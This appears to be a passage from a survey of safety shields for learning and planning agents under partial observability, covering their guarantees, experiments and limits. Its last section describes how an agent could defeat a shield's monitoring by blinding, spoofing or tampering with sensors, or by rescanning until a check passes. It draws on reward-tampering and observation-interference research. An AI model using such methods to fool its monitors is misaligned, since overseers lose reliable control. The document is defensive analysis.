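An analysis of supports can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the doorway robot has no camera but makes repeated trips, and the corridor is freshly occupied or clear each time. The robot must get through infinitely often and meet a person only finitely often. Before its $n$th passage it waits for $n$ "clear" reports in a row, and if it gets a single "person" report, it leaves and tries again later. If the detector's errors are independent, the probability that a person is there is 2.6% on the first passage, 0.3% on the second and 0.03% on the third. The expected number of people it meets over infinitely many passages is about 0.03, so with probability one it meets only finitely many. But the support is {occupied, clear} at every entry, so an analysis of supports finds no policy that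 works. Belly and colleagues' example has the same structure, with an error that halves at each step.

No better finite summary can fix this in general. It is undecidable whether some policy for a POMDP can meet such goals with probability one, meaning that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every model. This holds even for the goal "from some point on, never visit these states again".

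Belly and colleagues find that analyzing supports becomes reliable again if the agent keeps learning its exact state. A model is *weakly revealing* if, whatever the agent does, it learns its exact state infinitely often with probability one. In such models, the analysis is exact for goals of the form "visit these states infinitely often" and "from some point on, stay out of those", but it still fails for the robot's combination of the two, which remains undecidable. In a *strongly revealing* model, every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. The analysis is then exact for all the goals they study, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. The doorway with a camera meets neither condition, because the robot can choose never to look.

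In *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023) extend shielding to agents with a limited battery. They keep the battery level outside the model's states, since including it would multiply the number of states by the battery's capacity. They show that the standard analysis of supports does not carry over directly, so they construct a larger model that pairs each support with a guess at the true state. For each support and action, the resulting shield stores the lowest battery level at which the action is still safe. It allows every policy that is sure to reach the goal without running out of power.

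Their shield relies on a battery gauge, which can be inaccurate as long as its error has a known limit. If the gauge is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the designer can subtract $\varepsilon$ from the reading, round down and pass the result to the shield. The true level is then always at least as high as the level the shield uses.

### What the theorems guarantee, and about which model

Carr and colleagues apply these shields to learning agents. For an avoid specification, they state that every policy that takes only allowed actions is winning. A reach-avoid specification needs one more condition, because the doorway robot could obey the shield and wait forever. The policy must also be *fair*, meaning that if the agent keeps returning to a situation, it keeps trying every action the shield allows there. A fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the target with probability one. A policy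 is fair if it gives each allowed action a positive probability, and most learning agents explore in roughly this way.

How closely the partial model, which lists only the possible transitions, has to match reality depends on the specification.

For an avoid specification, the partial model must include every transition that can really happen, but it may also include transitions that never happen. The paper's sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, requiring every transition in the partial model to be real. The formal statement is correct, as the doorway example shows. Suppose people can walk into the corridor but the model leaves this out. The camera shows nobody, and after the robot waits for a minute, the support is still {C}. The shield then lets the robot enter, and it may hit someone. Now suppose the model includes people coming in when in fact they cannot. After the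 wait, the support is {O, C}, so the robot has to look again before it enters, which takes time but does no harm.

For a reach-avoid specification, the model must allow exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. If the model allows a person to leave but in reality the person never can, the shield treats {O} as winning. The robot then waits and looks forever without arriving.

Both theorems assume that the partial model's observation function is correct and let only its transitions and rewards differ from reality. The shield doesn't use the observation probabilities, so an error in the detector's 0.9 or 0.05 is harmless, but the model must be right about which observations are possible in each state. If the camera misses one person in a million and the model treats a miss as impossible, an image of an empty corridor wrongly removes O from the support, and the guarantee no longer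 holds. The designer can list the miss as possible, but then looking never rules out O, and the shield never lets the robot enter. The theorems also don't cover a camera that someone has blocked or altered, unless the designer makes the camera's condition part of the state.

### What happened when agents learned behind these shields

Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six simulated grid problems. In *Rocks*, the agent has to collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones. In *Refuel*, a rover has to cross the grid without running out of energy. In *Evade*, *Avoid* and *Intercept*, the agent must escape, keep away from or catch other robots. *Obstacle* is the maze of traps described above. Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds.

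An agent using REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, trained for 5,000 episodes on each problem. An episode could contain at most one violation. The table gives the average number of violations across the six problems.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
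| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the specification in 63% of its training episodes. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield acted fell from one to zero, so the agent was gradually exposed to the consequences of its own choices. It learned to avoid nearly all the unsafe actions, though the low number of violations during learning is partly due to the shield still acting at many steps. The five violations after learning may be acceptable where a violation is merely unfortunate, but the shield has to stay on where the consequences are more serious.

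The two zeros match the theorems' predictions and confirm that the software behaves as proved. They are little evidence of how the shield would perform on a robot whose model might be wrong, because the simulator used the same transitions and observations as the model behind the shield.

Carr and colleagues found that telling an agent which states were possible helped it learn faster but did not make it safe. In one run of *Obstacle*, an unshielded agent had several possible positions, and it estimated the values of moving west, south, north and east at about 733, 784, 606 and 687. It went south, the best move on average. After moving south once more, it hit a trap and lost 1,000 points. Another unshielded agent received the observation, the set of possible states and the list of actions that the shield would have allowed, but it still did much worse than a shielded agent that saw only the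 observation.

A run of *Evade* shows how a shield can lead an agent to gather information without instructing it to. The agent must reach an exit while a faster robot pursues it. The agent sees only two cells in each direction, but instead of moving it can scan the whole grid. At step 9, the shield blocked a move south, and the agent went east. At step 25, the shield blocked both south and east, because the pursuer might have been close enough to catch the agent. The agent scanned, which reduced the number of possible states. Like the doorway robot's camera, the scan is a safe action that can make other actions safe.

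Learning was often faster with a shield, since the agent spent less time in episodes that ended badly. In *Obstacle*, an agent that moved at random hit a trap after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In *Evade*, the gain was small because the collisions that the shield prevented were rare even without it, and a shielded agent that moved at random still reached the exit in only 8% of episodes.

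A shield can also make the agent do worse. In *Refuel*, an unshielded rover in very short episodes often reached its goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The shielded rover turned back to recharge, and the episode ended before it reached the goal. It would have arrived eventually, but the theorems set no limit on how long that takes.

### Shields for agents that plan as they go

A planning agent can use the same shields. It chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and plans again, instead of learning a policy in advance. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to a widely used planner called POMCP. POMCP simulates thousands of possible futures from the current belief and picks the action with the best average outcome. To save computation, it represents the belief by sampled states, called particles.

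In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a robot crosses an icy six-by-six grid. Each move takes it one cell forward with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. When the robot was two cells west of an obstacle, the unshielded planner sent it east, and it slid into the obstacle. Sheng and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this. *Prior pruning* removes unsafe actions from the current choice before the planner starts simulating. *On-the-fly backtracking* also removes them inside the simulated futures.

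Backtracking generally led to higher rewards than prior pruning, because with prior pruning the planner still judges an action partly by future moves that the shield will block. On a refuelling problem with 470 states, the average return was 904.5 with backtracking, −261.6 with prior pruning and 741.9 without a shield. Planning time per step was similar with and without a shield. The shielded versions never entered an unsafe state in ten runs of each problem they could complete, while the unshielded planner entered between 0.5 and 192 unsafe states per run on average.

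However, using particles weakens the guarantee. A support must include every possible state, however unlikely, but a sample can miss the unlikely ones. If the doorway robot, without its camera, receives three "clear" reports in a row, the probability that the corridor is occupied is about 0.0003, assuming independent errors. A sample of 10,000 particles, the number that Sheng and colleagues drew at the start of a run, would contain no "occupied" state about 5% of the time. The shield would then compute the support as {clear} and let the robot in.

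Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for prior pruning and rely on having enough particles. Backtracking checks the same kind of sample, so it faces the same risk. Carr and colleagues avoid it by computing the support from the model's transitions. A planner could do the same and use its particles only to estimate rewards.

### Splitting the model into parts

Computing the winning region for a whole model soon becomes too slow. With a one-hour limit, Sheng and colleagues could not compute it for three of their nine test problems. For these they divided the model into smaller ones, such as the four rooms of a building, and computed a region for each. They started with the room that contains the target, then used its winning entrances as the targets for the neighbouring rooms, and so on outwards. The union of these regions is a winning region for the whole building.

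This worked on all nine problems, the largest of which had 1.2 million states. On that problem, the shielded planner avoided every unsafe state, but its average return was 540 with backtracking, compared with 1,008 for the unshielded planner. On the largest refuelling problem, the shield raised the return from −199 to 934.

Splitting can lose winning supports. In another example, a robot stands just inside a room with obstacles ahead and to one side. Its only safe move is back into the room it came from, where it can then re-enter at a better spot. The method misses this route because the first room, considered alone, offers no certain way to reach a winning entrance, so it excludes the robot's position from the region. The shield remains safe but blocks a robot that could have reached its target.

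*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* gives each part of the state space its own shield, which tracks the possible states in that part. The agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. If a robot might be in either of two rooms, the shield for each room can block a move. The paper proves that the combined shields satisfy the avoid specification as long as the parts cover every state and include every possible starting state.

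The tiger problem shows why the same method does not by itself guarantee that the agent reaches its target. If the model is split by the tiger's side, the shield for "tiger on the left" allows listening and opening the right door, and the shield for "tiger on the right" allows listening and opening the left door. Either shield alone would let the agent reach the prize. Together they allow only listening, so the agent is safe but listens forever. For reach-avoid specifications, the paper describes how to assign each part of the model its own targets, but its theorem on combining shields covers only the avoid case.

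Combined shields were faster to compute on the larger problems. For a maze with 257 states, one shield for the whole model took 6,314 seconds to compute, while the combined shields took 1,504. For a maze with 401 states, the single shield was still unfinished after $10^5$ seconds, more than a day, while the combined shields took 1,605 seconds. On the smallest maze, the combined shields took slightly longer than the single one. Agents with combined shields also needed somewhat more training on small problems, and during learning they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. Both reached 95% after training.

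The paper's claim that it can handle environments "two orders of magnitude larger" is harder to confirm. Where it reports the size of the full model, the largest model that the combined shields could handle has at most about five times as many states as the largest that a single shield could handle in the same problem family. The claim may refer to supports, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states, but the paper does not report how many there are. Its violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are probably not an independent measurement, because they are identical to the averages that Carr and colleagues reported over six problems, and this paper tests only four. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, mostly by cutting the grid into quarters. They suggest that an algorithm could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them,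 but leave this to future work.

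## What can a shield promise when sensor error rates are only estimated?

Support-based shields need a sensor that can rule states out. A camera whose images pass through a neural network rarely can, because the network may occasionally mistake almost any scene for another. The designer must therefore use probabilities, which are estimated from a limited number of tests. For example, the doorway detector's rates of 0.9 and 0.05 might come from a trial in which it detected a person in 90 of 100 occupied corridors and raised a false alarm in 5 of 100 clear ones. The true rates could be higher or lower.

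A *threshold shield* allows an action if its estimated probability of being safe reaches a set value. After one "clear" report, the estimated probability that the corridor is clear is 0.974, so a shield with a threshold of 0.97 lets the robot in. But this estimate assumes that the detector misses exactly 10% of people. The 95% confidence intervals from the trial run from 4.9% to 17.6% for misses and from 1.6% to 11.3% for false alarms. With the worst values in both intervals, the probability that the corridor is clear is

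$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.887}{0.8 \times 0.887 + 0.2 \times 0.176} \approx 0.953,$$

which is below the threshold. Whether the robot may enter therefore depends on how the shield treats the uncertainty in the error rates.

Two recent designs address this problem. Both adapt a shield built for perfect perception, which lists the allowed actions for each true state, so that it can be used by an agent that has to estimate its state.

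### Allowing only what is safe in every predicted state

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers. Under certain conditions, the set contains the right answer with a probability the designer chooses.

The method needs calibration data, which are labelled examples that were not used to train the classifier. Each example gets a score, which is high if the classifier assigned the true state a low probability. For $N$ examples and a required probability of $1 - \alpha$, the cutoff is the $k$th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 825 calibration images and a required probability of 99%, the cutoff is the 818th smallest score. For a new image, the predicted set contains every state whose score is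 no higher than the cutoff.

The conformal shield allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield allows it in every state in the set. Suppose a plane is following the centre line of a taxiway, and the set contains "at the left edge, heading left" and "at the right edge, heading right". Only a right turn is safe in the first state and only a left turn is safe in the second, so the shield blocks every action, which is called a *stuck state*.

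The perfect-perception shield can also cause stuck states. Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available, so they always left the agent something to do, even if every option was dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on the risk of each action, which can leave the agent with no allowed action. If the limit is 10%, they prove that a shielded agent with perfect perception stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $0.9^n$, provided that it starts safe and cannot reach a stuck state. The second condition can fail. In one system they construct, such an agent gets stuck with probability as close to one as desired.

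The conformal shield itself has no such theorem. The paper's abstract says that the shield results in "local safety", meaning that each allowed action is probably safe at the moment the agent takes it. The body of the paper presents this guarantee as a goal and leaves the proof to future work. This is hard to prove because the calibration data come from an unshielded agent acting at random, and a shielded agent will encounter different situations.

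The paper tests the conformal shield on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the plane. A neural network sorts each camera image into one of 15 states, which combine five distances from the centre line with three headings. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a model, then gives the robot's chances of failing, getting stuck, or finishing a run of up to 30 steps. The robot fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. When the required probability rose from 95% to 99.5%, the robot became less likely to fail but more likely to get stuck. With an ordinary shield, which used only the network's single answer, the robot never got stuck but was generally more likely to fail. The robot was more likely to finish a run with the conformal shield than with the ordinary one at 95%, but less likely at the higher settings.

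### Putting bounds on each error rate

The conformal shield uses only the latest image. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead use the whole history of actions and observations. They assume the designer knows how actions change the state but must estimate how often perception is wrong. Their model is an *interval POMDP*, which gives each observation probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value.

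The method works as follows:

1. For each true state $s$ and observation $o$, count how often labelled examples of $s$ produced $o$. From the counts, calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a type of confidence interval that has at least its stated coverage for any sample size.
2. After each action, use the transition model to update every belief in the current set.
3. When an observation arrives, apply Bayes' rule with every value that the intervals allow.
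4. Find the lowest and highest probability that each state can now have. These limits define the new set of beliefs, called the *belief envelope*.
5. For each action, find the belief in the envelope that makes the action least likely to be safe. Allow the action if this worst-case probability is at least the threshold $\beta$.

The exact set of possible beliefs is too complicated to track, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The shield therefore calculates the limits in step 4 with linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers can solve efficiently. This requires a looser version of the calculation in step 3, so the envelope contains every possible belief and some impossible ones. As a result, the shield can block a safe action, but it never allows an action that the exact calculation would block.

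Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states that never change. The current belief puts the probability of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then makes an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. State 1 is least likely if its prior probability is 0.4, its observation probability is 0.7 and that of state 2 is 0.4:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.538.$$

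It is most likely at the opposite ends of the ranges:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.871.$$

If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield with a threshold of 0.6 blocks it, because 0.538 is below the threshold. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would estimate the probability of state 1 at 0.727 and allow the action.

At the doorway, the interval shield with a threshold of 0.97 keeps the robot waiting after one "clear" report. The robot may enter after two in a row because, if the errors are independent, the probability that the corridor is clear is then at least 0.990 even with the worst error rates. More test data would also help. If the detector had made 100 misses and 50 false alarms in ten times as many trials, the worst-case probability after one report would be about 0.969 instead of 0.953.

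### What the guarantee is worth after 20 steps

The threshold makes each chosen action safe for the true state with probability at least $\beta$. Suppose that such an action keeps the agent in its safe set of states with probability at least $\gamma$. Each step then preserves safety with probability at least $\beta\gamma$, and over $H$ steps,

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H.$$

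The bound depends on the true error rates lying inside the intervals, which the designer can guarantee only with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, if the designer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, the bound would hold for at least 95% of the resulting shields.

In all of Scarbro and Mangal's tests, $\gamma$ is 1, so only the threshold matters. A threshold of 0.95 guarantees a safety probability of only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ over 20 steps. A 95% guarantee over the same 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.9974, and a 99% guarantee would require about 0.9995. With the worst error rates in its intervals, the doorway detector would have to report "clear" three times in a row to meet the 0.9974 threshold and four times to meet the 0.9995 threshold.

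Actual safety can be much better than the bound, which assumes that every step carries the largest risk the shield permits. In the taxiing test described below, the interval shield with a threshold of 0.95 avoided failure in 66% of runs, compared with the guaranteed 36%. However, the 66% includes the 26.5% of runs that got stuck. The theorem covers only actions that the shield allows, so a real plane would need a separate fallback for stuck states. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another reading, stopping or alerting a human operator, but they don't analyze which to choose.

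### Failing less often but getting stuck more

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on four simulated problems:

- *TaxiNet* (16 states, 16 observations): a plane follows the centre line of a taxiway, with error rates based on data from a real perception system.
- *Obstacle* (50 states, 3 observations): a modified version of the problem that Carr and colleagues used.
- *CartPole* (82 states, 82 observations): a moving cart balances a pole.
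- *Refuel* (344 states, 29 observations): also adapted from Carr and colleagues, but the agent can no longer observe directly whether it has crashed or has any fuel left.

They compared five shields. The *envelope* shield is the interval method described above. The *sampling* shield tracks 500 sample beliefs consistent with the intervals, which is faster but can miss the worst case. The *single-belief* shield treats the estimated error rates as exact. The *latest-observation* shield does too, and it also ignores the history. The *support* shield, by Carr and colleagues, ignores probabilities.

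The same trained agent acted behind every shield, and the shield replaced each blocked action with a random allowed one. A run counted as failed if it reached an unsafe state, as stuck if the shield blocked every action, and otherwise as completed. Each condition had 200 runs. For the four shields that use a threshold, Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values from 0.50 to 0.95 and reported the one with the fewest failures.

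The table gives the results for TaxiNet and Obstacle when the simulator drew each run's error rates at random from the intervals.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | TaxiNet: completed | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck | Obstacle: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Sampling | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8.5% | 86% | 5.5% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
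| Latest observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Support | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield on both problems, but on TaxiNet the size of the advantage depends on the threshold. The table compares the envelope shield at a threshold of 0.90 with the single-belief shield at 0.95. At 0.90, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of runs and got stuck in 1%. It completed 63%, compared with 53% for the envelope shield. In another TaxiNet experiment, which varied the width of the intervals, the envelope shield's lowest failure rate was 27.0%, with 19.5% of runs stuck, and the single-belief shield's was 29.5%, with 0.5% stuck. Sampling error also matters, because with 200 runs the 95% confidence intervals for the two TaxiNet failure rates in the table (20–32% and 29–43%) overlap slightly.

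On Obstacle, much of the improvement came from stopping runs early. Among the runs that did not get stuck, the envelope shield failed in 28% and the single-belief shield in 34%, a much smaller gap than between the 5.5% and 16% across all runs. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful it is to stop.

The support shield was useless on TaxiNet. The perception system confuses the plane's positions so often that no reachable support is winning, which leaves the winning region empty. 9% of runs still failed, which is puzzling because a shield with an empty winning region should allow no actions.

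The envelope shield was too slow to run on the other two problems, CartPole and Refuel. It was hardly needed on CartPole, because a single observation nearly identifies the state. Each of the other four shields failed in at most 1.5% of CartPole runs and never got stuck. On Refuel, the single-belief shield never failed but got stuck in 84% of runs. The latest-observation shield with a threshold of 0.50 completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%. A designer who could accept that failure rate would have no reason to use a more complex shield.

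The envelope shield needs much more computation than the single-belief shield, even on small problems. On TaxiNet, each decision took the single-belief shield about 9 microseconds and the envelope shield about 83 milliseconds. Some of the envelope's caution also comes from approximation. On average, its worst-case safety estimate was about 0.05 lower than the lowest value found by sampling.

#### The "adversarial" test

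Scarbro and Mangal also ran each problem with error rates chosen to cause failures. With these rates on TaxiNet, the envelope shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 37.5% and got stuck in 14%.

This adversarial test is mild because the search could choose only error rates inside the learned intervals and had to keep them fixed for the whole run. The search was also short. On most problems it ran ten rounds of ten candidates, and it judged each candidate on only five runs. Where the envelope shield could run, the search looked for rates that would defeat it, and the same rates were then used to test the other shields. On Obstacle, the single-belief shield failed less often under these adversarial rates than under random ones (12% compared with 16%). The results therefore provide little evidence about how the shields would perform against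 a real adversary, or with an agent whose own actions push the error rates outside the intervals.

#### The conformal shield in the same setting

A separate TaxiNet experiment compared these shields with the conformal shield. It used the simulated camera data from the 2025 study, so its failure rates can't be compared with those in the table. At a required probability of 99.5%, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, leaving 2% completed. The envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, and the single-belief shield failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%. At 95%, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs.

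The conformal shield's disadvantage is plausible, because the shield ignores the history and the relative probabilities of the states in its set. The precision of the comparison is less clear, because the paper reports 200 runs for every entry, but the confidence intervals for the belief-based shields are as wide as 100 runs would produce. The experiment used the same perception data throughout, so it did not test what happens when the agent's policy changes.

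### How a new policy can break a conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes *exchangeability*, meaning the calibration examples and the new example are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the $N + 1$ places in the ranking, so it is among the $k$ lowest with probability at least $k/(N+1)$. The formula for $k$ makes this probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

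A policy affects which situations the agent encounters, so a new policy can break this assumption even if every sensor works as before. At the doorway, the detector's report is correct on 94% of visits. Suppose a new policy brings the robot to the corridor at busy times, when a person is there on 80% of visits instead of 20%. The detector's error rates stay the same, but its report is now correct on only 91% of visits, so a guarantee of 94% based on the earlier visits would no longer hold. The effect on safety is larger, because the share of "clear" reports that come from an occupied corridor rises from 2.6% to 30%.

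#### Correcting after each miss

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design that adjusts its predictions as the agent runs. It plans a robot's route among moving pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps. The shield draws a circle around each predicted position and blocks actions that could take the robot too close to it.

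The radius of the circle depends on the last 30 prediction errors and on an error allowance $e_t$, which changes after every step:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,(\delta - m_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate of 5%, $\eta$ is a learning rate of 0.0008, and $m_t$ is 1 if the last prediction missed and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the allowance by 0.00076, which tends to enlarge the circles, and a hit raises it by 0.00004, which tends to shrink them. The changes balance when 5% of predictions miss.

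The method does not need exchangeable data, but its guarantee is weaker. Under it, the robot keeps its distance at least 95% of the time on average over a long run. A robot that kept its distance for 950 steps and then came too close for the next 50 would still meet this standard. Sheng and colleagues also assume that the robot always knows where every pedestrian is and is uncertain only about its own position.

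The adaptive shield was tested in three simulated settings with up to 200 pedestrians, whose movements came from recordings of real people. The robot kept its distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time with the adaptive shield, 93.1% to 96.9% with a shield that treated the predictions as correct, and 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield. The pedestrians followed recorded paths and could not react to the robot, so the tests did not include shifts in which the agent's behaviour changes the behaviour of the people around it.

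#### Adding a margin before the policy changes

In the main example of *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025), a self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone around that path. How closely the pedestrian follows the prediction depends on how the car drives, which in turn depends on the size of the zone. Data from a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car are therefore not exchangeable with data from when the car accelerates.

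The method starts with a zone large enough to be safe, such as one with a radius of 2 metres. The car drives repeatedly under one plan, and the measured prediction errors give a smaller radius valid for this plan. Before the car switches to a new plan, the method increases the radius by a margin proportional to the largest change in the car's controls. The guarantee then carries over to the new plan, and the process repeats.

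The margin relies on a known limit to how strongly the pedestrian's movements depend on the car's. This limit must hold for small changes in the car's movements as well as large ones. The margin would have to be very large for a pedestrian who crosses if the car is doing 29 km/h but waits if it is doing 30, and people at a kerb do make decisions of this kind.

Later work has the same difficulty. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, and it adds an offset that again assumes a bound on the effect of the policy change. Another approach gives more weight to the calibration examples that the new policy is more likely to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) observes that such weights are hard to calculate in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data, and that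 this has held back the use of these methods.

#### Why bounds for each state are less vulnerable

The interval shield avoids part of this problem because it estimates the error rates separately for each state. At the doorway, the busier schedule changes how often the corridor is occupied but not how often the detector misses a person who is there, so the intervals remain valid under the new policy. However, the shield's model must also include the fact that the corridor is now occupied on 80% of visits, and the method assumes that this part of the model is correct.

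The protection also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people near the door and 18% of people at the far end. If the two positions are equally common, the overall miss rate is 10%, as in the trial. If the robot's new schedule brings it to the door only when people are at the far end, the miss rate for "occupied" rises to 18%, just outside the interval of 4.9% to 17.6%. A model with separate states for the two positions would avoid this problem, but it would need enough labelled examples of each.

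Changes in the environment can alter the error rates even in a finely divided model. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and road visibility among the conditions that may differ between calibration and use. Fog, for instance, could make a camera miss more people in every position. If the labelled data contain no foggy days, adding more clear days will only narrow the intervals around error rates that don't hold in fog.

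## How do an agent's own actions change what a shield reads?

Fog makes a camera less accurate whatever the robot does. But a robot can make its own camera less accurate, for example by splashing mud on the lens. Its error rates then depend on the actions of the agent that the shield is supposed to restrain. An agent can influence a shield's input in four ways, which differ in what they alter.

| Form of influence | What the agent alters | Example at the doorway |
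|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | where the sensor points, or whether and when it takes a reading | The robot turns its camera towards the wall. |
| Blinding | how much the reading reveals | The robot hangs a cloth over the lens. |
| Spoofing | what reaches a working sensor | The robot holds a photograph of an empty corridor in front of the lens. |
| Tampering | the sensor, or the software between it and the shield | The robot changes a setting so that the detector never reports a person. |

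The last three are forms of interference. The first is part of normal operation, since a camera has to point somewhere.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe similar cases in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* for reward functions, which also depend on observations of the world. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. This is closest to tampering, because the fault is in the device. In another, an AI system builds a "delusion box" around itself and so controls everything its sensors receive, which is spoofing on the largest scale. In their small grid world, one tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits it. They compare the fakes, which move with the agent, to little pictures taped to the camera lens.

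Whether an action blinds or spoofs a sensor can depend on the software. If a cloth over the lens makes the detector report "no image", the shield can detect the problem. But a detector that can report only "person" or "clear" may report "clear", and the cloth then has the same effect as the photograph.

### Choosing whether and when to measure

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an AI assistant that can choose whether to turn on logging. The assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. If it first turns logging on, the user sees whether the installation worked. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on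 average, so the user doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on.

At the doorway, skipping a measurement leaves the shield with less information, but none of it is false. If the robot never takes a reading, its belief that the corridor is occupied stays at 0.2 and its support stays at {occupied, clear}. A shield based on either one keeps blocking entry, so the robot loses time but nobody gets hurt. By contrast, a permit-by-default rule lets a robot that switches off its detector enter on every visit, and it meets a person on 20% of them.

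A rule that uses only the latest report lets the robot scan repeatedly until the detector reports "clear". If a person stays in the corridor and the detector's errors are independent, each scan has a 10% chance of missing them. A robot that scans once enters an occupied corridor on 2% of visits. This rises to 8% if it may scan up to five times, 13% with up to ten scans, and 20% without a limit, even though the detector works as tested.

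A shield that uses the whole history does not have this weakness. After the reports "person", "person" and "clear", its belief that the corridor is occupied is still about 0.90. The conformal shield and the latest-observation shield use only the current reading, so they are as vulnerable as the simple rule.

A designer could make the robot take a reading before each attempt to enter, but measuring can itself be risky. Carr and colleagues mention switching on a light, which is useful and safe in most situations but not during a gas leak.

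### Why turning a camera resembles holding up a picture

A robot can stop seeing a person in a corridor by turning its camera towards the wall or by holding a photograph in front of the camera. A standard POMDP treats these actions the same way, even though the first seems like an ordinary movement and the second like a trick. Its state can include the camera's direction and the photograph's position, and its observation function maps that state to an image. Both actions change the state but not the function.

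Everitt and colleagues therefore define interference by how observations relate to the facts that matter for the task, instead of to the full state. They write the observation at time $t$ as

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t).$$

Here $S_t$ contains the task-relevant facts, such as whether a person is in the corridor. The added variable $\Theta^O_t$ describes how those facts produce the observation. The agent interferes if it moves $\Theta^O_t$ outside its intended range of values. An agent that turns its head also changes $\Theta^O_t$, but often keeps it within that range.

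They loosely define the relation by how the observation would change if someone changed the fact. At the doorway, putting a person in a clear corridor raises the probability of a "person" report from 0.05 to 0.9. If the robot turns the detector slightly, the 0.9 might fall to 0.85, which the designer could accept. Both probabilities are close to zero if a photograph is in front of the lens or the detector faces the wall. An ordinary movement can therefore leave the intended range too, because the definition depends on the action's effect and not on how suspicious it looks.

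Somebody still has to choose the range, and checking it is difficult. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer can run a program on any input, but the relation between the world and an observation takes a state of the world as its input. For example, someone has to stand in the corridor to check the detector at the doorway.

The added variable also doesn't represent the state estimator, which processes the observation afterwards. Everitt and colleagues represent the estimator by a separate variable and show how a change to it can reverse an agent's behaviour. One estimator might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the doorway shield reads the first number as the probability that the corridor is clear. If the order changes, the shield treats a corridor that is probably occupied as probably clear,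 even though every sensor works. Either tampering or a routine update to the estimator could cause this.

### Interference as a degraded signal

Emmons and colleagues give a definition that doesn't depend on an intended range. They study games in which a human and an AI assistant share a goal but observe different things, and the assistant's actions can affect what the human observes. In the doorway example, the shield corresponds to the human and the robot to the assistant.

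Their definition compares two signals. Let $P(\cdot \mid s)$ be the probabilities of the first signal's values in state $s$, and $\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s)$ those of the second. The second signal is *at most as informative* as the first if there is a random procedure $F$ such that, for every state $s$,

$$X \sim P(\cdot \mid s) \;\Rightarrow\; F(X) \sim \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s).$$

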